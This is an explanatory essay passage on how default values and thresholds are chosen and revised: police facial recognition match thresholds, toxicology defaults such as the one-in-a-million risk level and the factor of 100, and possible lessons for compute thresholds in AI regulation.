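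The people harmed by a false match, who are those already in the database, also had no part in the decision. The police should have deleted some of their photographs. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before 5 December 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, also criticised how the police had introduced the technology.

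The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia, and says it can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. In 2025 the Home Office expected the software to be in use in 2026. By November 2026 the date had moved to 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government also plans a law requiring independent evidence that such systems aren't biased, and a regulator with the power to pause their use.

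### From the laboratory to the street

Even a carefully tested threshold applies only to conditions like those of the test. The laboratory found no false matches in 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.90, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. The real database holds roughly 100 times as many photographs as the test database. If the false match rate grew in proportion, it could be as high as 8%.

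Each group's share of the false candidates also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its results at a threshold of 0.70 to match the people whom police arrest. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the false candidates, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would have made up 37% of the false candidates. The laboratory concludes that whom the police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the software does.

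Essex Police borrowed a threshold from different software. To justify its live system, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" so that error rates would be similar for all groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the figure came from the laboratory's tests of NEC's software, which London's police use, while Essex uses software from Corsight. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that the laboratory found no significant bias in NEC's software at 0.60 or above, but did find it at 0.58. That made 0.6 a reasonable choice for NEC's software, but there was no such evidence for the same number on Corsight's scale.

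Essex seems to have been lucky. Biometric Update reports that when the laboratory later tested Corsight's software at the force's actual threshold of 55, it found no significant differences between groups. The software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist in that test, but only 50.7% when Cambridge researchers evaluated a trial with paid actors at the same threshold.

In hiring, people dropped the assumptions that there were enough applicants for a ratio to be meaningful and that an agency would go on to investigate. In face recognition, they dropped assumptions about who is in the database, whom the police search for, and how much harm each error does. A user who knew only "0.8" could not have worked out any of these assumptions from the number.

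## What rules do older fields have for replacing a default?

Toxicologists also have to set limits for thousands of chemicals, usually without good evidence of how each one affects people, so they fill the gaps with default values. Several of the best-known defaults began as guesses. Toxicologists have argued since the 1950s about when to replace defaults, and regulators now have some fairly clear rules for doing so.

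### One in a million

The most famous default in American environmental policy is an extra cancer risk of one in a million from lifetime exposure to a substance. It goes back to *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), by Mantel and Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute. They pointed out that no experiment can prove a substance absolutely safe. If 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, at 99% confidence. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 100 million would take about 460 million tumour-free mice.

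Mantel and Bryan therefore proposed picking a very small risk, calling it "virtual safety" and calculating the dose that matches it. They used 1 in 100 million and openly described the choice as arbitrary. To get from the tested dose to the safe one, they assumed that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk at least one standard deviation down a bell curve. On that curve, 4.5% is 1.695 standard deviations below the middle and 1 in 100 million is 5.612 below it. The difference is 3.917, so the safe dose is the tested dose divided by

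10^3.917 ≈ 8,300

With a risk level of one in a million, the divisor would be about 1,100, and the permitted dose would rise about sevenfold. If the risk level stayed the same but each tenfold cut in dose moved the risk by two standard deviations, the divisor would be about 90, and the permitted dose would rise about ninetyfold. The assumption about the curve affects the permitted dose far more than the risk level does, but someone who hears only "one in a million" can't tell which curve was assumed.

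Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traced how the one-in-a-million risk level spread. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed to decide how sensitive a test for cancer-causing animal drugs in meat had to be, because the law allowed no residue at all. In 1973 it proposed Mantel and Bryan's risk level of 1 in 100 million, but it changed this to one in a million in the final rule of 1977. The FDA had asked for comments on the risk level but received only two comments on the proposed rules. It described one in a million as "essentially zero" and stated that the figure did not represent an acceptable level of residues. Other agencies later used the same figure as the highest acceptable risk from pesticides and hazardous waste sites.

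Kelly asked federal and state agencies, two former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and several campaign groups where the number came from. None could document its origin, though one person thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning. When asked about the original 1 in 100 million, Mantel replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat." Kelly was a toxicology consultant who thought the standard made cleanups far too expensive, so her account of the FDA's rules is a critic's. But Mantel and Bryan's own paper confirms that the original number was arbitrary.

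The move from meat to waste sites also changed how many cancer cases the one-in-a-million limit allows. If 300 million people eat a residue that carries a risk of one in a million, about 300 of them will develop cancer because of it over their lifetimes. If 1,000 people live near a waste site with the same individual risk, the expected number of cases is 0.001. A regulator weighing the cost of a cleanup against the harm it prevents would probably want different limits for the two situations.

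The EPA's 1990 rules for hazardous waste sites partly restored the number's original role. According to Kelly, they made one in a million a "point of departure" for discussion. Officials can depart from this default and set a final target of up to 1 in 10,000, or occasionally higher. The rules list features of the site and the cleanup method that officials should consider when choosing the target.

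### The factor of 100

For most effects other than cancer, toxicologists assume that a chemical does no harm below a certain dose. To set a limit for people, they take the highest dose that had no visible harmful effect on animals and divide it by 100. If that dose is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the limit for people is 0.5 mg per kilogram a day.

Lehman and Fitzhugh, two FDA scientists, proposed this factor of 100 in 1954, and a United Nations expert committee on food additives adopted it a few years later. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, describe how its meaning then changed. The UN committee wanted it to cover differences between species, illness among consumers, errors in estimates of what people eat and the possibility that several additives do more harm together. By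 the early 1980s, toxicologists were explaining it as 10 × 10, with one ten because people might be ten times as sensitive as the test animals and the other because some people might be ten times as sensitive as others. In 1981, another UN body decided that mixtures of pesticides needed no special allowance, mainly because there were few data and very many possible combinations. Nobody lowered the factor when it stopped covering mixtures, and some regulators still assumed decades later that it covered them.

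In the early 1990s, the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of ten again. One part covers what the body does to the chemical, such as how fast it absorbs and excretes it (toxicokinetics). The other covers how strongly the body reacts to the amount that reaches its tissues (toxicodynamics). An international programme on chemical safety adopted a modified version in 1994:

| Difference | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Combined |
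|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Between one person and another | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The decimals make the values look better supported than they were. Renwick worked from a few medicines and artificial sweeteners, and admitted that his data could justify a factor of 10 for the first cell alone. With the other cells unchanged, the total would have been 10 × 2.5 × 10, or 250. As Martin and colleagues explain, he chose values that multiplied to 100 so that nobody would have to re-evaluate every known toxic substance.

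The split is useful anyway, because a regulator with good data on one part can replace that part and keep the default for the rest. In 2026, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) applied this reasoning to an artificial sweetener in its *Re‐evaluation of sucralose (E 955) as a food additive*. The only harmful effect in the animal studies was a loss of body weight, which probably came from sucralose acting directly on the gut. The amount reaching the blood was therefore irrelevant, and EFSA's experts concluded they could set both toxicokinetic factors to 1. If the other two factors stay at their defaults, the total falls from 100 to about 8, and the permitted dose is more than 12 times as high.

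Data can also make a limit stricter. Cats break down certain chemicals poorly, so EFSA's experts may add a factor of 5 for cats when they assess an animal feed that contains one of these chemicals.

EFSA's *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, lets an assessor depart from any default if they explain why. It also distinguishes default values, such as an adult's weight, which should be typical, from uncertainty factors, such as the factor of 100, which tend to be cautious. People often confuse the two, and an assessor who treats a typical value as a cautious one will think that a limit has a margin of safety it doesn't have.

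The guidance drops some defaults altogether. EFSA no longer needs a standard figure for how much people eat and drink, because it has survey data on more than 106,000 Europeans. But it keeps the factor of 100, because so many countries use it that EFSA doesn't think it can change the factor alone. Bennekou and colleagues want an international group to re-examine the factor's scientific basis.

### The weight of an adult

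Body weight is a simpler default. Risk assessors divide the amount of a chemical that someone takes in by the person's weight, so a heavier default gives a lower dose per kilogram. From 1991, the EPA's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites assumed that an adult weighs 70 kg. *Human Health Evaluation Manual, Supplemental Guidance* (Stalcup, 2014), a directive of 6 February 2014, raised this to 80 kg, a figure from the EPA's 2011 handbook on exposure. According to the EPA's *Body Weight* (2015), the data behind the handbook's recommended weights date from 1999 to 2006, so they were at least seven years old when the programme adopted the new value.

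The same directive raised the default for an adult's drinking water from 2 to 2.5 litres a day. For water that contains 10 micrograms of a contaminant per litre, the results are:

| Defaults | Daily dose per kilogram | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 litres, 70 kg | 0.286 micrograms | – |
| 2 litres, 80 kg | 0.250 micrograms | 12.5% lower |
| 2.5 litres, 80 kg | 0.313 micrograms | 9% higher |

The new weight alone would have made contaminated water look safer, but both changes together make it look more dangerous. Cancer estimates also depend on the number of years of exposure, and Stalcup cut the default time that an adult lives near a site from 24 to 20 years. All three changes together lower the adult part of the lifetime dose by about 9%. An agency that updates only the default somebody has complained about can therefore move its estimates in the wrong direction.

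EFSA looked at similar evidence and kept its default adult body weight at 70 kg. The average in its surveys is 75.9 kg for adults under 65, so the default overstates an average adult's dose per kilogram by about 8%. Bennekou and colleagues consider this close enough for a first estimate, since EFSA's assessors normally use each survey participant's recorded weight. The World Health Organization uses 60 kg because its value has to suit the whole world. All three choices are reasonable. Each body has published its number and the reason for it, so anyone who needs a different weight can redo the calculation.

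### When evidence should beat a default

In 1994, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed how the EPA used defaults for air pollutants and other chemicals. In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, the committee accepted that the agency needed defaults, but wanted it to identify each default whenever it used one, explain the scientific and policy reasons for it, and set more formal criteria for departing from it. Without such criteria, officials could make exceptions case by case without recording why, which would damage the agency's credibility.

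The committee couldn't agree on the criteria. It concluded that the choice depends on values as well as science, because it involves deciding how to respond to uncertainty. Two appendices set out the disagreement. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argued that scientific plausibility and caution are equally important, and that any assumption should meet both standards. The opposing appendix in the National Academies report acknowledged that the EPA already chose its defaults this way, but expressed doubt that the same standard was useful for deciding when to depart from them.

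Suppose the default factor for differences between species is 10, and a new study of one chemical puts the real figure at about 3 but can't rule out 12. A regulator who wants the best estimate will replace 10 with 3, but one who follows Finkel will keep the 10, because 3 is plausible but not cautious. Both accept the study, so a better description of its results won't resolve their disagreement. The agency has to decide beforehand whether it wants the best estimate or a cautious one.

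The council returned to the subject in *Science and Decisions* (2009), when disputes over credibility and delays were holding up many assessments. It again asked for clear standards of evidence for replacing a default, and it wanted the EPA to recognise unwritten defaults. For example, if an assessor leaves a chemical out of a calculation because nobody has tested it, the result is the same as if the assessor had assumed it is harmless. Nobody will ask for evidence for that assumption unless someone states it.

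The EPA seems to have followed the advice on stating its defaults better than the advice on departing from them. The 2014 directive lists about forty defaults, with the old value, the new value and a source for each. For some, the source is just an earlier EPA document. For example, the default for how much soil an adult swallows, 100 mg a day, comes from the 1991 guidance. Stalcup replaced two national defaults, for fish and home-grown produce, with advice to use local data. But he didn't specify how good those data must be, or what evidence would justify changing the remaining defaults. On cancer, critics were still complaining in 2001 that the agency relied on general assumptions from the 1970s and sent mixed signals about whether it would keep them.

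### Who pays for the evidence

Even clear criteria can favour whoever can afford the studies. Mantel and Bryan's method makes the advantage easy to calculate, because a larger study without tumours justifies a higher dose:

| Mice tested, none with tumours | "Safe" dose as a share of the tested dose |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1/190,000 |
| 100 | 1/8,300 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 |

Under Mantel and Bryan's rule, a company that tests 1,000 mice may use 190 times as much of its chemical as one that tests 10, even if the chemicals are equally safe. Mantel and Bryan saw this as a merit because it gives manufacturers a reason to test thoroughly. They were right that a rule should reward good evidence. The older method, which divides a dose that showed no harm by 100, can do the opposite. If a dose harms 5% of animals, a study of 10 animals has a 60% chance of finding no harm, while a study of 50 has an 8% chance.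 The smaller study is therefore more likely to produce a lenient limit. Toxicologists now prefer the benchmark dose method, which takes the quality of the study into account.

Letting companies choose which results to submit creates a more serious problem. Suppose regulators use a default factor of 10 for 30 chemicals, and the right factor is 3 for ten of them, 10 for another ten and 30 for the rest. If the companies study all 30 but submit only results that lower the factor, the first ten chemicals get a factor of 3 and the other twenty stay at 10. The last ten then have limits three times too high. Every submitted study is honest and every departure from the default is correct, but all the departures favour the companies.

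A regulator can correct this by requiring companies to register studies in advance and submit all of them, or by paying for some studies itself. It can also make the default strict enough that companies lose by not submitting data. Martin and colleagues support precautionary rules partly because such rules give companies a reason to produce better data. But companies may prefer not to look for harm if clear evidence of it would make the rules much stricter, as the abstract of *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking* describes.

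### What carries over to AI

AI regulation has rules and proposals that resemble several of these, though the resemblance may be accidental. A developer can rebut the EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption much as a food company can submit data on its additive. The Commission can also be stricter than the default by designating smaller models, which is like the extra factor for cats. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office list the points at which developers make judgements, which is close to the National Research Council's advice to identify every default. When Anthropic and OpenAI treat a model as dangerous because they can't show otherwise, they follow something like Finkel's principle. Erben and colleagues suggest that enforcement authorities pay for experiments on training efficiency, which would make the regulator less dependent on evidence from companies.

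The AI Act has no equivalent of the split factor of 100. A developer has to rebut the whole presumption at once, but a regulator could let developers use evidence to replace the assumptions behind it one at a time. For instance, a developer with good test results could use them in place of the assumption that compute predicts ability, while the regulator kept a cautious default for how much risk a given ability brings. A small developer might manage this even if it couldn't afford to analyse every possible harm.

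Regulators could also borrow EFSA's rule on rounding. Its assessors round a limit to one significant figure only if this changes the value by less than 10%, and otherwise keep two. The middle of the Commission's list of eight general-purpose models was about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Rounding that to 10^23 lowers it by a third, so under EFSA's rule it would have stayed at 1.5 × 10^23. Two figures would suggest more precision than eight models can support, but they would show readers that the number came from data.

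The comparison with AI is weakest on how long evidence stays valid. A chemical doesn't change, so a careful rat study from 1980 still describes the same substance. Toxicologists can pool decades of results to check a default, and one analysis that Bennekou and colleagues cite covers 2,200 rat studies of 436 pesticide ingredients. EFSA could also reuse its 2012 calculations of how much rats and mice eat, because nothing suggested that the animals had changed. An AI developer can alter a model's abilities with a few weeks of extra training, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

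Slow revision does more damage in AI than in older fields. The EPA took 23 years to raise its default adult body weight by 14%, but an error of that size is small compared with a safety factor of 100. EFSA's review of its defaults lasted from 2022 to 2026. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest AI training runs will use roughly 250 to 600 times as much compute after four years.

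Exemptions for AI models go out of date too, because the test results that justify them apply only to the version the developer tested and the tools available at the time. EFSA's findings on sucralose, by contrast, will still apply to sucralose in ten years. Setting an end date for each exemption would be safer than relying only on the developer to report changes, because the developer may not notice that users have found a way to make an old model much more capable.
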